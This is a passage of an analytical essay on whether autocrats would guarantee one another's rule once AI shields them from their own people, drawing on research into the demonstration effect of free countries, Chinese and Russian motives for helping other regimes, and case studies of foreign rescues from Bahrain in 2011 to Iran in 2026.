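No experiment covers Politburo members, so the evidence on elites is mostly biography. Some of it fits Caplan's argument very well. Alexander Yakovlev, Gorbachev's chief ally in opening up the Soviet press, had studied at Columbia University in New York and then spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. Boris Yeltsin was shaken by a visit to an ordinary supermarket in Houston in 1989.

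But many rulers have seen free countries up close without learning to value freedom. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, and Bashar al-Assad trained as an eye doctor in London before he ruled Syria and fought a civil war to keep power. Both took over from their fathers, and Caplan expects hereditary dictators to be the most willing to give up power peacefully. Deng Xiaoping visited Singapore in 1978 and admired it, but Singapore was an example of how to get rich under one dominant party.

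Whether insiders think their own country is winning may matter more. The economist Vladimir Popov argues on PONARS Eurasia, a site for scholars of the former Soviet Union, that the Soviet elite tolerated living worse than Westerners as long as the gap was closing. Soviet productivity grew by about 6 per cent a year in the 1950s but only 1 per cent in the 1980s, and in Popov's account the elite lost faith in the system once the country stopped catching up. He cites no surveys of officials, and he illustrates the change of mood with an invented story about two Soviet ministers visiting Honduras. But the timing fits his argument, which would also explain why Stalin's generation could know that America was rich and stay loyal.

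If Popov is right, the danger from free countries depends heavily on how fast the ruler's country is growing. An autocracy that used AI to grow as quickly as its free rivals would have much less to fear from the goods in their shops. It would still have to worry about officials who want to be safe from arrest.

### What would AI change?

How AI would change the demonstration effect is mostly guesswork, because the studies above predate modern AI. But Chen and Yang found that the main obstacle was that people didn't look for uncensored information, and AI could make them more or less likely to do so.

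A ruler could use AI to give each person an endless supply of entertainment in their own language and to their own taste. If Kern and Hainmueller are right about why East Germans liked West German television, this would keep people content without letting in foreign news. Filters could also become harder to notice. When Instagram was blocked, millions of people learned that the government was hiding something, but they might not notice if software removed one report from a foreign news page. A state that could fake convincing videos of misery abroad could also persuade people that real videos of prosperity there were fake.

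On the other hand, machine translation lets people who know only their own language read foreign material. The East Germans were unusual in sharing a language with the free country next door. A foreign AI assistant could also do continually what the newsletters did in Beijing, pointing out what is missing from the local news whenever somebody asks about a bridge collapse or a bank failure. So the ruler would want to control which assistants people use at least as much as which websites they visit. He probably could, at least for most people, since running a good model takes hardware that is easier to police than a shortwave radio.

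AI would probably weaken Caplan's dilemma most by replacing the elite who are exposed to foreign ideas. The Soviet Union needed physicists who read American journals and diplomats who lived in Washington. If AI systems did most of the research, translation and intelligence analysis, far fewer people would have to know the outside world well, and the ruler could isolate his officials without falling so far behind. But the best models learn from enormous amounts of text, including a great deal that praises liberty, and removing all of that material might make them worse. The ruler would also still need a few people who knew enough about foreign AI to tell him honestly that his own was inferior.

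80,000 Hours suggests that AI could help to prolong rulers' lives, which might make succession rarer too. Suppose, for illustration, that each new leader has a one-in-five chance of dismantling the system. With a new leader every 20 years, the regime has about a 33 per cent chance of surviving five successions in a century. With one every 50 years, it has a 64 per cent chance of surviving two. Longer reigns would therefore help the regime a great deal, but would not make it safe.

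Automated forces would also raise the stakes of each handover. In the past, colleagues could remove a reluctant or reforming heir, as Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. An heir who controlled automated forces could ignore his colleagues and free the country if he wanted to. Even if machines replaced the soldiers who might refuse to shoot, he could still refuse to give the order, unless the last ruler had left the machines in charge. So the example of free countries would still threaten an entrenched ruler, mainly by influencing his few likely heirs and perhaps his children.

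### Would a cartel need to silence small free states?

If every great power became an autocracy, each ruler would have less to fear from foreign examples even without an agreement, and so less reason to collude with the others. A regime guarantee would then have to cover other dangers, such as sabotage and the recruitment of insiders on a scale that only a great power could carry out.

The threat would shrink but not disappear. People can envy a richer autocracy, or one that arrests fewer people, and East Germany's objections to Soviet magazines show how dangerous a milder ally can be. The members of a cartel might therefore want a promise that none of them would liberalise. That promise would be nearly worthless, because the leader most likely to liberalise is an heir who never agreed to it.

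A free great power would be even harder to bargain with on this point. It could agree to stop broadcasting into its rival's territory, but it could not offer to stop being rich and free. A non-interference bargain is therefore poorly suited to limiting the demonstration effect.

Small free states are different because great powers can coerce them, but they can matter more than their size suggests. In parts of medieval Europe, a serf who escaped to a town and stayed for a year and a day became free, so even a small town could unsettle the estates around it. Autocratic great powers have acted together against such places before. In 1823 Austria, Prussia and Russia pressured the Swiss into restricting their newspapers and political refugees. The Congress of Vienna had made Kraków a free city under the protection of the same three powers, and it became a centre of Polish nationalism. After an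 uprising there in 1846, Austria annexed it with the consent of the other two.

Those cases also show the limits of a common interest. The Swiss dropped their restrictions in 1829 and stayed independent. Kraków had Polish readers in all three empires, so all three wanted to silence it. Usually a free state bothers one ruler much more than the rest. Taiwan shows Chinese people a democracy in their own language, which is a problem for Beijing but hardly one for Moscow. A rival might protect such a state because it embarrasses another ruler, or leave the work of silencing it to the ruler it bothers most.

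Good translation would make these interests more alike. If a Russian could follow Taiwanese news and comedy as easily as a Chinese viewer can, Taiwan would be a nuisance to both governments. The rulers still might not invade, because filtering at home would be cheaper and free states can be useful places to bank, trade or buy chips. They would more likely start by demanding that small countries control their own press, as the great powers once demanded of the Swiss.

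## Do China and Russia promote autocracy or defend themselves?

Rulers who help one another today may have reasons that would disappear once AI protected them from their own people. Suppose a friendly dictator is losing power, and a great power could save him only by accepting sanctions, spending money or losing soldiers. A government that helps him only because his fall might encourage protesters at home will abandon him if the losses grow large enough, while one that values dictatorship for its own sake might accept far greater losses. China and Russia are today's strongest autocracies, so their behaviour is the best available evidence of which kind of government would decide whether to guarantee a foreign ruler.

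### What counts as promoting autocracy?

Arco Escriche (2025), in *China in the EU's Southern and Eastern Neighbourhoods*, quotes a strict test that the political scientist Oisín Tansey set in 2016. Under it, a foreign government promotes autocracy only if it clearly intends to strengthen autocracy as a form of government and an ideological commitment to autocracy is a significant part of its motive. Propping up a dictator to keep a naval base would not meet this test, however long it kept him in power.

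Other researchers use weaker concepts. Christian von Soest writes about democracy prevention, in which a government tries to stop democracy from taking hold abroad because it fears for its own rule. Such a government has little reason to care who rules on another continent, unless it thinks democracy might spread from there. A government can also supply cameras, police training and other tools to anyone useful to it.

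China and Russia can also spread autocratic practices simply by setting an example. Researchers using plagiarism software have found that Central Asian states copied Russian laws restricting protests and civil society groups, but the copying doesn't show whether Moscow pushed for these laws or local officials found them online. Walker (2026) argues in *China’s Global ‘Concierge Services’ for Fellow Authoritarians* that Chinese aid to Russia, Iran and other countries spreads secrecy, censorship, surveillance and corruption. Chinese aid could have these effects even if China's leaders don't care what kind of government Iran has.

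### The case for self-interest

By the end of the 2010s, most specialists had concluded that autocracy promotion in Tansey's sense barely existed. Lucan Way doubted that Russia was spreading autocracy as such. Kurt Weyland thought that regimes with strong ideologies do try to export them, but that few such regimes remain. Julia Bader found that Chinese leaders had shown no significant interest in other countries' regime types. Laurence Whitehead pointed out that governments resisting democracy had no common goal to unite them. *Understanding and Interrupting Authoritarian Collaboration*, a later evidence review from the international election-support foundation IFES, similarly concludes that autocrats work together mainly to protect their own political and personal survival.

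Russia's treatment of its neighbours has often fitted this view, including two actions that a government committed to autocracy would hardly have taken. In 2010, during a quarrel with Belarus, NTV, a Russian television channel owned by the state gas company's media arm, broadcast films attacking the Belarusian dictator Alexander Lukashenko under the title *The Godfather*. In 2019 Russia joined the United States and the European Union in backing a coalition against Vladimir Plahotniuc, the oligarch who dominated Moldova, although part of that coalition was pro-European.

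Russia has become more ambitious since Way wrote. It has imposed its own officials, passports and school curriculum on occupied parts of Ukraine. *The Illiberal International*, an essay on cooperation among autocrats and their sympathisers, describes covert Russian funding of friendly parties and attempts to influence elections in France, Moldova and Romania. Some of this may reflect hostility to liberal democracy. But Russia would also benefit from foreign governments that opposed sanctions and stopped arming Ukraine, so it would have reason to help such parties even if it did not care whether other countries were democratic.

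The evidence on China is clearer because Beijing has had to respond to several revolutions in which it had little at stake. Arco Escriche examined its conduct between 2010 and 2024 in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya, Syria, Ukraine, Belarus and Georgia. When Tunisians overthrew President Ben Ali in January 2011, Chinese officials stayed silent. In March a Chinese vice foreign minister flew to Tunis, said China respected "the choice of the Tunisian people" and announced $6 million in aid. China later congratulated the winner of Tunisia's 2014 presidential election and praised the country's transition.

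The same events alarmed China's leaders at home. In February and March 2011 censors banned the word "jasmine", the name of Tunisia's revolution, from the Chinese internet, and the authorities suppressed protests inspired by North Africa in twelve cities. Beijing acted quickly to stop the revolution from spreading to China but did little to reverse it in Tunisia. If Beijing had been promoting autocracy for ideological reasons, it would at least have withheld the aid.

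Syria is Arco Escriche's main exception. China used its UN Security Council veto to shield Bashar al-Assad's government. She attributes this to a general fear of outside powers overthrowing governments rather than to any special attachment to Assad. That seems right, since China had let a resolution on Libya pass in March 2011, and NATO's air campaign then helped bring down Muammar Gaddafi. A veto is also one of the easiest ways to help a dictator.

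Arco Escriche also cites earlier work that found no evidence that China intends to promote autocratic values abroad. This finding is hard to weigh, because a secretive party may never write down its intentions. In 2016 Xi Jinping spoke of offering a "China solution" to humanity's search for better social systems, though he has also said that China will not export its model. *The Illiberal International* reports that the Chinese Communist Party trains party leaders and officials from several African countries. At least one participant said the sessions showed what a government can achieve "without the messiness of democracy". This training is the best evidence that China is trying to promote autocracy, but it could also be a way to make friends in parties that may govern for decades.

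### What does Beijing mean by security?

Greitens (2025), in *China, Regime Security, and Authoritarian Collaboration*, gives the most useful account of why China helps other autocracies. She told a US congressional commission that Xi uses "national security" to mean regime security, which involves preserving the socialist system, the Communist Party's leadership and Xi's own place at the core of that leadership. Internal security comes first, and foreign policy supports it. The head of a research institute attached to China's Ministry of State Security describes external matters as "auxiliary" to the internal work.

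This explains why the Chinese officials who deal with foreign partners on security often come from the police and internal security services rather than the army. It also explains why China is more likely to help its partners control their own territory and people, while the United States mostly helps its partners fight wars.

In December 2023 China and Vietnam, both ruled by communist parties, agreed to cooperate on protecting regime security. The dangers they named were separatism, "peaceful evolution" (the communist term for gradual subversion by the West) and colour revolutions, the mass protests that brought down rulers in Georgia and Ukraine in the early 2000s. China and Russia had promised to oppose colour revolutions in a joint statement in February 2022. These texts are among the closest things present-day governments have to a public guarantee of each other's regimes, although neither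 commits one government to rescue the other.

Greitens thinks Beijing and Moscow have drawn closer partly because both see the United States as a threat to their hold on power as well as their borders. She expects Beijing to keep exporting tools of authoritarian control where this makes the Party safer, but not to impose one model on countries where that would be unnecessary or backfire.

China's choice of customers supports her view. In unpublished work with Edward Goldring, she found that a country's strategic partnership with China was the strongest predictor of whether it had received Chinese surveillance technology. Some customers are democracies that want to reduce violent crime. Others, such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, accept security help from both China and the United States, which would be odd if either power were choosing partners to promote an ideology.

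### How widely does China help?

If China wanted to keep autocrats in power because they were autocrats, we would expect it to help most of them, especially those in trouble. *Security ties between autocracies* (Mokry, 2026) provides a way to check this. Mokry chose ten of the world's 107 autocracies to represent different regions, sizes and degrees of repression. She searched Chinese government websites, Chinese newspapers and international news databases for the ten countries' security dealings with China between 2019 and 2024.

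Mokry's depth scores for contacts and for regime security depend on how often officials dealt with each other and how senior they were. She measured durability by dividing the number of years with recorded activity by the number of years from the first activity to the last. For example, two governments that held talks in 2019, 2021 and 2023 would score 0.6, or three years out of five. She also recorded who took part, from heads of state down to military attachés and think-tank experts.

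| China's partner | Help with staying in power | Other ties that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Deep, over several years | Far more military exercises than anyone else, and supplies for its war in Ukraine |
| Vietnam | Deep, but no activity beyond a single year | Joint coastguard patrols |
| Iran | Deep, but no activity beyond a single year | Frequent official contacts and some exercises |
| Turkmenistan | Police and counter-terrorism work over more than one year | Few |
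| Nigeria | None that lasted | Arms and officer training |
| Saudi Arabia | None that lasted | Drones and missiles |
| Myanmar | None that lasted | Arms |
| Cuba, North Korea and Sudan | None that lasted | Few |

Russia is by far China's closest partner among the autocracies. Mokry's score for joint exercises with China, which multiplies their number by their length, was 36 times higher for Russia than for Iran, which ranked second. In 2023 Russia got about 90 per cent of its imported microelectronics and nearly 70 per cent of its imported machine tools from China. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, China's contacts with Moscow crowded out those with most of the other autocracies.

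A government devoted to autocracy in general would not behave as China has. The rulers of Myanmar and Sudan were both fighting civil wars by 2023, and Mokry found no lasting Chinese help with regime security for either, though Myanmar did get weapons. North Korea is China's only treaty ally, yet its recorded security ties with China were among the shallowest.

Mokry relied on public sources, however, and governments hide this sort of help more carefully than any other. North Korea is especially hard to study. She also defines security ties as repeated dealings that serve a regime's survival, so she assumes the motive and can't test it. Her study does show that China is selective. Russia gets so much support because it is a large neighbour with nuclear weapons and the same main rival, and China might well support it almost as strongly if it were a democracy hostile to Washington.

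### Is there an autocrats' network?

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *As Democracy Falters Worldwide, Authoritarians are Winning* (2026), Joshua Kurlantzick argues that autocracies have moved from occasional deals to regular, long-term collaboration against democracy. The Globalist's *The Global Authoritarian Alliance* (2026), which credits the same think tank, lists four goals for these regimes: to keep other authoritarians in power, degrade democracy in many countries, challenge its standing as the best form of government, and build alternatives to the postwar international order.

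Kurlantzick could be right about the network even if the self-interest school is right about motives. A ruler might want other autocrats to survive because each one that falls makes his own position look weaker. But regular meetings don't show that he would sacrifice much to save them. *The Illiberal International*, which gives almost as worried an account as Kurlantzick's, stresses that no single centre directs the cooperation in the way Moscow directed the world's communist parties between the wars.

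Kurlantzick draws partly on the Authoritarian Collaboration Index, a database that the non-profit Action for Democracy published in 2026. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, it contains about 72,000 events from January 2024 onwards, in seven categories: diplomatic and legislative dealings, money, military and technological help, propaganda, network-building, information exchange, and transnational repression (pursuing critics abroad). The events include dealings with authoritarian-leaning governments and opposition parties as well as with full dictatorships.

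Action for Democracy's researchers used large language models to compile their list because nobody could read enough news to do it by hand. They started with categories from political science, then used the models to find matching events in public sources and sort them. Machine Learning for Peace's *Resurgent Authoritarian Influence*, a separate dataset on Russian and Chinese influence, was built similarly from more than 120 million news reports covering over 66 countries. Its researchers trained a language model to recognise reports of 22 kinds of event, such as media campaigns and cyber operations, and used keywords to pick out those that involved Russia or China.

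Researchers can use language models to track thousands of dealings too minor for historians to notice, but only if somebody has published something about them. The software must recognise that dozens of articles about a summit describe one event, and it cannot detect a secret promise between two intelligence chiefs. This is a serious gap in a study of regime guarantees, because the most important promises may be the least public.

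Russia appears in 28.6 per cent of the Index's events, China in 23.9 per cent and Iran in 12.4 per cent. To Vima adds these figures and reports that the three countries account for about two-thirds of all collaboration. But the shares of the ten most active countries add up to about 124 per cent, so an event such as a meeting between Xi and Putin must count towards both countries' shares. If one event in twenty involved both Russia and China, for example, the share involving at least one of them would be about 47 per cent, not 52. The three countries therefore account for at most two-thirds of the events, and probably less.

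The trend is also uncertain. To Vima describes significant growth in these collaborations, but *The Illiberal International* cites the Index for more than 45,000 events in 2024 alone. That would leave only about 27,000 of the 72,000 for the whole period afterwards, a steep fall. The two figures may come from different versions of the database, but either way they don't show that collaboration is accelerating.

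Size also explains some of the ranking. China is the largest trading partner of more than half the world's countries, so its officials meet officials from democracies and autocracies alike. To show that autocracies favour one another, the Index would have to compare their dealings with what is normal for two countries of their size and distance apart. India, an electoral democracy by many measures, ranks seventh, which suggests that the method counts a good deal of ordinary diplomacy.

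The kinds of event matter more than the number. Of Russia's events, 40.6 per cent are diplomatic or legislative, 25.8 per cent are economic and 14.8 per cent are military. Only 2.9 per cent, or roughly 600 events, concern repression. Some of these may have mattered enormously to the people involved, but every event has the same weight in the Index, whether it is a handshake or an arrest.

The count also doesn't measure how much a government would sacrifice. Friendly states have sent observers to praise fake elections in Russia, Venezuela and Myanmar, paying for little more than flights and hotel rooms. Moscow gave Assad asylum after he lost Syria, which demanded far less than fighting on for him. IFES distinguishes coordination, which includes agreements that nobody gains by breaking, from cooperation, which is harder because each side is tempted to cheat. Praising each other's elections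 is coordination, while promising to stop subverting a rival is cooperation. The 72,000 events were easy for governments, so they provide very little evidence about whether rulers would keep such a promise.

Motives are just as hard to determine. Several Muslim-majority states have deported Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, to China. Action for Democracy takes this as a sign that shared authoritarian values override religion, but a government that only wanted Chinese loans would have done the same.

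### What would entrenched rulers still want for one another?

Self-interest explains most of China's record and much of Russia's. If that remains true, AI would remove one of the main reasons autocrats help one another today, which is fear that revolution will spread. Chinese censors banned "jasmine" because they feared people in Beijing would copy people in Tunis. A ruler whose machines obeyed him and could handle any crowd would have much less to fear from a revolution abroad. He might still worry about what his heirs would learn from it, but probably not enough to spend billions saving a distant dictator.

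He would still care about the dangers that AI doesn't remove, such as a foreign intelligence service tampering with his models or recruiting his engineers. Only two or three governments could do this well, and he would want promises from them. So he would probably offer fewer guarantees and be more selective about who received them. He might offer restraint to a rival great power while abandoning small allies, unless one of them had a port, mine or chip factory he needed.

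China and Russia could also lose their common enemy. Greitens's account implies that fear of the United States helps hold them together. If an entrenched ruler with no interest in spreading democracy took power in Washington, Beijing and Moscow would have less reason to cooperate, though all three governments might then have reason to bargain.

American policy has already moved partly in that direction. In July 2025 the US government told its diplomats to avoid commenting on the fairness of foreign elections, and it has dismantled the agency that funded many pro-democracy groups. If only fear of American democracy promotion held China and Russia together, their ties should now be weakening. But American forces seized Venezuela's ruler, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and the Iran war followed within months. Other autocrats could reasonably conclude that Washington still removes rulers, though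 by different methods.

A ruler who was really committed to autocracy, by contrast, would keep helping foreign dictators after his own position was safe, and could afford to help more because he would spend less on protecting himself at home. Yet he might be a worse partner for another great power, because people with an ideology usually want their own kind of autocracy. The Soviet Union and Mao's China both promoted communism abroad, but they quarrelled over what it meant, and by 1969 they were shooting at each other across their border. They would have had less to fight about if their rulers had wanted only to stay in power.

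Kurlantzick describes a routine network, which suggests that much of the cheap help would continue whatever rulers believed. Police academies would still invite foreign officers and ministries would still hold their annual forums, since stopping would offend partners and save little money. That could keep control technology moving between countries for years without making an expensive rescue more likely.

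Help for other autocrats might even increase before it fell. AI would replace soldiers and police officers gradually, so a ruler halfway through the change would still fear a revolt. He might fear it more than before if his officers realised machines were about to take their jobs and decided to act while they still could. During those years he would still have his old reasons to support other autocrats, and he would have much better tools to offer them.

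## When have autocrats rescued one another, and when have they not?

The strongest help a foreign government can give a ruler in trouble is a rescue intervention, in which it sends forces, money or advisers to stop his opponents from overthrowing him. The rulers of Bahrain, Syria, Belarus and Kazakhstan have all received one since 2011. But Bashar al-Assad's allies let him be overthrown in December 2024, and nobody saved Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela from American forces in January 2026. Iran has been fighting the United States and Israel since February 2026, and Russia and China have sent it supplies but no troops.

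These cases mostly fit recent IFES research, which found that autocrats are less likely to join forces against outside enemies but often expect their allies to help them against threats at home.

### Three rescues with very little fighting

In February 2011 huge crowds, mostly from Bahrain's Shia majority, occupied a roundabout in the capital and demanded that the Sunni royal family give up much of its power. King Hamad asked the other Gulf monarchies for help. On 14 March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police officers from the United Arab Emirates arrived, the Saudis over a 25-kilometre causeway. Two days later Bahrain's own forces cleared the roundabout while the foreign forces guarded important sites. An independent commission later found no evidence that the foreign forces had abused anyone. Many of the soldiers and police left that summer.

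The Gulf states had also promised Bahrain $10 billion over ten years. Saudi Arabia succeeded in keeping a fellow Sunni monarchy in power next to its oil-producing Eastern Province, where many Saudi Shia live.

The Belarusian ruler Alexander Lukashenko needed even fewer foreign personnel to stay in power. In August 2020 he claimed 80 per cent of the vote in a presidential election, and hundreds of thousands of people marched against him. Workers at state factories and state television went on strike. Russia sent media workers to replace the striking television staff and promised a loan of $1.5 billion. Vladimir Putin also announced that he had formed a police reserve at Lukashenko's request, but would send it only if protesters started burning cars and seizing government buildings. He did not say how large the reserve was, and it never crossed the border.

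Lukashenko's own police made more than 30,000 arrests over the following months, and hardly any senior officers changed sides. But the Russian reserve may have mattered anyway. Riot police who were considering calling in sick could see that a much larger force backed Lukashenko, so they had less reason to fear answering to a new government. Russia benefited from its support in February 2022, when its army used Belarus as a base for invading Ukraine.

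Kazakhstan's government came closer to losing control. In January 2022, protests over fuel prices spread from an oil town to Almaty, the country's largest city, where crowds burned the city hall and occupied the airport. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev asked for troops from the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), a Russian-led alliance of six former Soviet states. The first landed within about a day. Some 2,500 soldiers, most of them Russian, guarded airports, power stations and other sites while Kazakh forces did the shooting. The official death toll was 238. The foreign troops had all left by 19 January.

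The CSTO had never sent troops to a member before, although according to IFES it had held at least 38 military exercises between 2002 and 2016. In June 2010, Kyrgyzstan's interim government asked Russia for soldiers to stop ethnic killings in the country's south, and Russia refused.

In the title of a 2023 article cited by IFES, Alexander Libman and Igor Davidzon ask whether the intervention in Kazakhstan was a "spectacle". The word fits because the troops' arrival showed wavering officials that Russia was backing Tokayev. That mattered because he was also fighting people in his own ruling group, so the intervention helped one part of the regime against another. During the same few days, he arrested his intelligence chief and took over the security council from his predecessor, Nursultan Nazarbayev, who had remained very influential.

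Moscow got little in return. That June, on stage beside Putin in St Petersburg, Tokayev refused to recognise the two breakaway territories Russia was sponsoring in eastern Ukraine.

### How did Assad survive in 2015 and fall in 2024?

Syria is the only case here in which foreign forces clearly decided the outcome. By the summer of 2015, Assad had been fighting rebels for four years, had just lost the province of Idlib, and was publicly admitting that his army was short of men. Iran had already sent money, officers and thousands of foreign fighters, including members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia it funds. IFES reports that Iran's leaders saw Assad as a critical ally against the United States and Israel, and that Russia wanted to resist what it regarded as foreign-sponsored regime change.

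Assad asked Moscow for help, and Russian aircraft began bombing his opponents on 30 September 2015. Russia sent a few dozen planes and a few thousand personnel, and Iran's militias supplied much of the infantry. Together with what was left of the Syrian army, they retook the rebel half of Aleppo in December 2016.

This rescue took far more lives and money than the other three. Russia admitted to more than a hundred military deaths, and in 2020 an Iranian member of parliament estimated that Iran had spent $20 billion to $30 billion. The rescue was also riskier, because American aircraft were flying in the same skies, and in November 2015 Turkey, a NATO member, shot down a Russian bomber. But the United States was not defending the rebels with its own army, and it set up a hotline with Russia to keep their pilots apart. In return for its help, Russia got an air base and a 49-year lease on a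 naval base on the Mediterranean.

On 27 November 2024 rebels attacked again from Idlib, and on 8 December they entered Damascus. By then Russia was concentrating on Ukraine, and Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader and many of its fighters that autumn. Russian planes bombed the advancing rebels but had hardly any ground troops to support. Four days before Damascus fell, Assad announced a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers. Putin later said that 350 rebels had entered Aleppo while 30,000 government troops and allied fighters retreated without a battle. He had a motive to blame the Syrians, but an army that fought hard would not have lost the country in twelve days. According to Putin, Russia then flew 4,000 Iranian-backed fighters out of Syria.

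Outsiders had replaced Assad's missing soldiers for nine years without giving the remaining ones a reason to fight for him. Their protection may even have weakened his army, because a ruler who expects foreigners to save him can neglect his own troops. Russia adapted quickly to his fall. In October 2025 Putin received Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, whose men Russian pilots had been bombing less than a year earlier. They had to discuss Russia's bases in Syria, among other things.

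### Why did nobody save Maduro?

Maduro's foreign backers had no time to organise a rescue. A Chinese envoy met him on the evening of 2 January 2026. American forces attacked Caracas at about two the next morning and captured him and his wife within two and a half hours.

Cuba was the one foreign autocracy that fought for him. It said the raid killed 32 members of its military and intelligence services. Cuba had supplied Venezuela's rulers with security men for years and depended on their oil. But a few dozen Cubans could not stop the world's most powerful armed forces, and Russia and China only condemned the attack. Even with a week's warning, either would have had to fight the United States in the Caribbean, thousands of kilometres from its own bases.

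Most of Venezuela's government stayed in place. Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez denounced Maduro's capture as a kidnapping and was running the country within two days. By June, according to Europa Press' *Delcy Rodríguez ve la captura de Maduro como un "punto de inflexión"* (2026), she was calling the capture a turning point and the return of diplomatic relations with Washington positive. The United States controls Venezuela's oil revenue and uses it to pressure her.

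Maduro's case complicates the idea of a regime guarantee, because such a guarantee could cover either the ruler or the ruling party. A promise to preserve Venezuela's ruling party would not have helped him, and protecting him personally would have required the cooperation of colleagues who managed well without him.

### What have Russia and China done for Iran?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start. Donald Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, urged Iranians to take over their government. They did not, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. The fighting has stopped and restarted. *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (Holland and Alashray, 2026) reported on 11 July that Trump had declared June's truce over.

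Iran's leaders had meanwhile used a 60-day negotiating period to rebuild their missile forces and strengthen the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the regime, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Ynet's *Iran prepares for wider war as Mojtaba Khamenei hardens strategy* (2026). In November, Euronews' *Iran says it can reopen Hormuz in two days* (2026) reported that Iran had offered to unblock the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil, if Washington met certain conditions. The regime was still in power in early December.

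Russia has given Iran a great deal of material help. The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, lists satellite data for attacks on American forces, parts for drones steered by fibre-optic cable, and a promise of hundreds of shoulder-fired launchers with thousands of missiles. It cites Ukrainian claims that Russian satellites photographed bases in Qatar, Turkey and the Indian Ocean before Iran attacked them.

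Russia's help to Iran was still growing at the end of the year. *Russia pledges support to Iran amid war with US* (Powers, 2026) reported that Putin told Iran's president in September that Russia was supplying "necessary goods". Russian engineers are now helping Iran with an engine used in some intercontinental missiles, according to *Russia Has Been Aiding Iran During the U.S. War* (International Business Times, 2026). Iran received information about the engine from North Korea in 2011 but had struggled to copy it.

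China's contribution is more commercial. Kurlantzick, in *The Iran War Is Highlighting—and Expanding—Authoritarian Collaboration*, reports that China has provided Iran with satellite navigation, radar and electronic warfare technology and has kept buying Iranian oil through tankers that evade sanctions. Walker, in Just Security, adds that North Korea has helped Iran keep parts of its missile programme going.

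None of these governments has fought for Iran's rulers as Russia fought for Assad. Saeed Jafari of Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, notes that no Russian or Chinese soldiers fought beside the Iranians and no Russian or Chinese jets defended their airspace. Iran may never have asked them to, perhaps because it expected a refusal. As of March, Moscow had not publicly confirmed reports that it was giving Iran information about American forces, according to the American radio station WHMI. In a Moscow Times column that month, Michel (2026) mocked Russia for doing little in public beyond complaining about international law.

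Russia has also made money from the war. Hardie (2026), in *Russia reportedly sending Iran drones for use against the US and Israel*, cites a Bloomberg calculation that the value of Russia's seaborne crude exports had doubled by March. Iranian drones use up American interceptors that might otherwise go to Ukraine. Russia gets both benefits from a long war, whether or not Iran's rulers end up safer.

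The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, cites a Politico report that Russia offered Washington a deal in which Moscow would stop sharing intelligence with Iran if the United States and its allies stopped sharing it with Ukraine. If the account is accurate, Russia was willing to trade away its intelligence support for Iran just after an air strike had killed Iran's supreme leader. Members of a great-power cartel could likewise give up their clients in exchange for something they valued more.

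Outside help has certainly made the war more expensive for the United States, but it may not be what has kept Iran's rulers in power. Nobody invaded Iran, and bombing alone rarely removes a government whose security forces stay loyal, as Iran's have so far. Kurlantzick, however, thinks the war shows how autocrats can survive with the help of others. In a column for Iran International, Mark Katz suggests that Russian surveillance equipment supplied before the war may have contributed to the government's survival, which is plausible but hard to test.

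Iran may also have lost its oil income. According to a headline in International Business Times, the US Treasury says Iran has failed to load any oil onto ships since late August. If so, China can buy only Iranian oil that was already at sea or in storage abroad, and Iran's rulers have lasted more than three months without new exports.

Marten and Saivetz (2026) argue in *Russia's Partnership With Iran* that Russia and Iran deeply distrust each other and that Moscow's current support for Tehran may be a high point.

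### When do rulers send troops?

The table compares the seven cases. Its judgements of cost and risk are rough, and for the three failures they refer to what a serious rescue would have involved.

| Case | Distance from the main rescuer or likely rescuer | Cost of a rescue | Risk of fighting a great power | Did the ruler's own forces hold? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, 2011 | A causeway from Saudi Arabia | Low | Very low | Yes | Ruler stayed |
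| Syria, 2015 | No border with Russia or Iran | High | Moderate | Only in part | Ruler stayed for nine years |
| Belarus, 2020 | Borders Russia | Low | Low | Yes | Ruler stayed |
| Kazakhstan, 2022 | Borders Russia | Low | Low | Yes, after losing control of parts of Almaty | Ruler stayed |
| Syria, 2024 | No border with Russia or Iran | Very high | Moderate | No | Ruler fled |
| Venezuela, 2026 | About 10,000 km from Moscow | Very high | Near certain | No | Ruler captured, government stayed |
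| Iran, 2026 | Across the Caspian Sea from Russia | Very high | Near certain | Yes | Government still in power in December |

Who was attacking explains Russia's choices better than distance does. Iran is much closer to Russia by sea than Syria is, and Russia and Iran trade across the Caspian, yet Russian pilots flew for Assad and not for the Khameneis. Assad's enemies in 2015 were mostly rebels with rifles and pick-up trucks. Iran's enemy was the United States, and no great power in these cases was willing to fight another to save a friend. Russia also had no treaty obliging it to fight for Maduro or for Iran.

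Rulers also seem to prefer rescuing those who need little help. In Bahrain, Belarus and Kazakhstan, local forces did the dangerous work, so we cannot tell whether the ruler would have fallen without outside help. That help may still have mattered, because security forces can hold when they know it is coming, and so a promise to send a small force can be more valuable than its size suggests. But when Assad's army dissolved in 2024, nobody tried to replace it.

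Seven famous cases cannot establish a rule. Less famous rescuers have fought harder. IFES notes, for example, that regional coalitions have fought alongside government troops against insurgents in Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Those governments, however, were not facing a great power.

### Could anyone rescue a great power's ruler?

The main weakness of this evidence is that nearly all of it concerns strong states saving weaker ones. Saudi Arabia could send Bahrain enough troops to matter because Bahrain is tiny, but China could not do the same for Russia. When Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries marched on Moscow in June 2023, the mutiny was over in about a day. Lukashenko, whom Putin had saved three years earlier, helped negotiate its end by telephone. China's foreign ministry afterwards called the mutiny Russia's internal affair and said China supported Russia in keeping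 the country stable.

Weaker partners sometimes fight for stronger ones. Thousands of North Korean soldiers have fought for Russia against Ukraine, and Hezbollah and Yemen's Houthis have fought on Iran's side in the present war. But they fought foreign enemies, and a few thousand North Koreans would be little use against a coup in the Kremlin. Most Russians would probably rally against a leader who needed them to stay in power.

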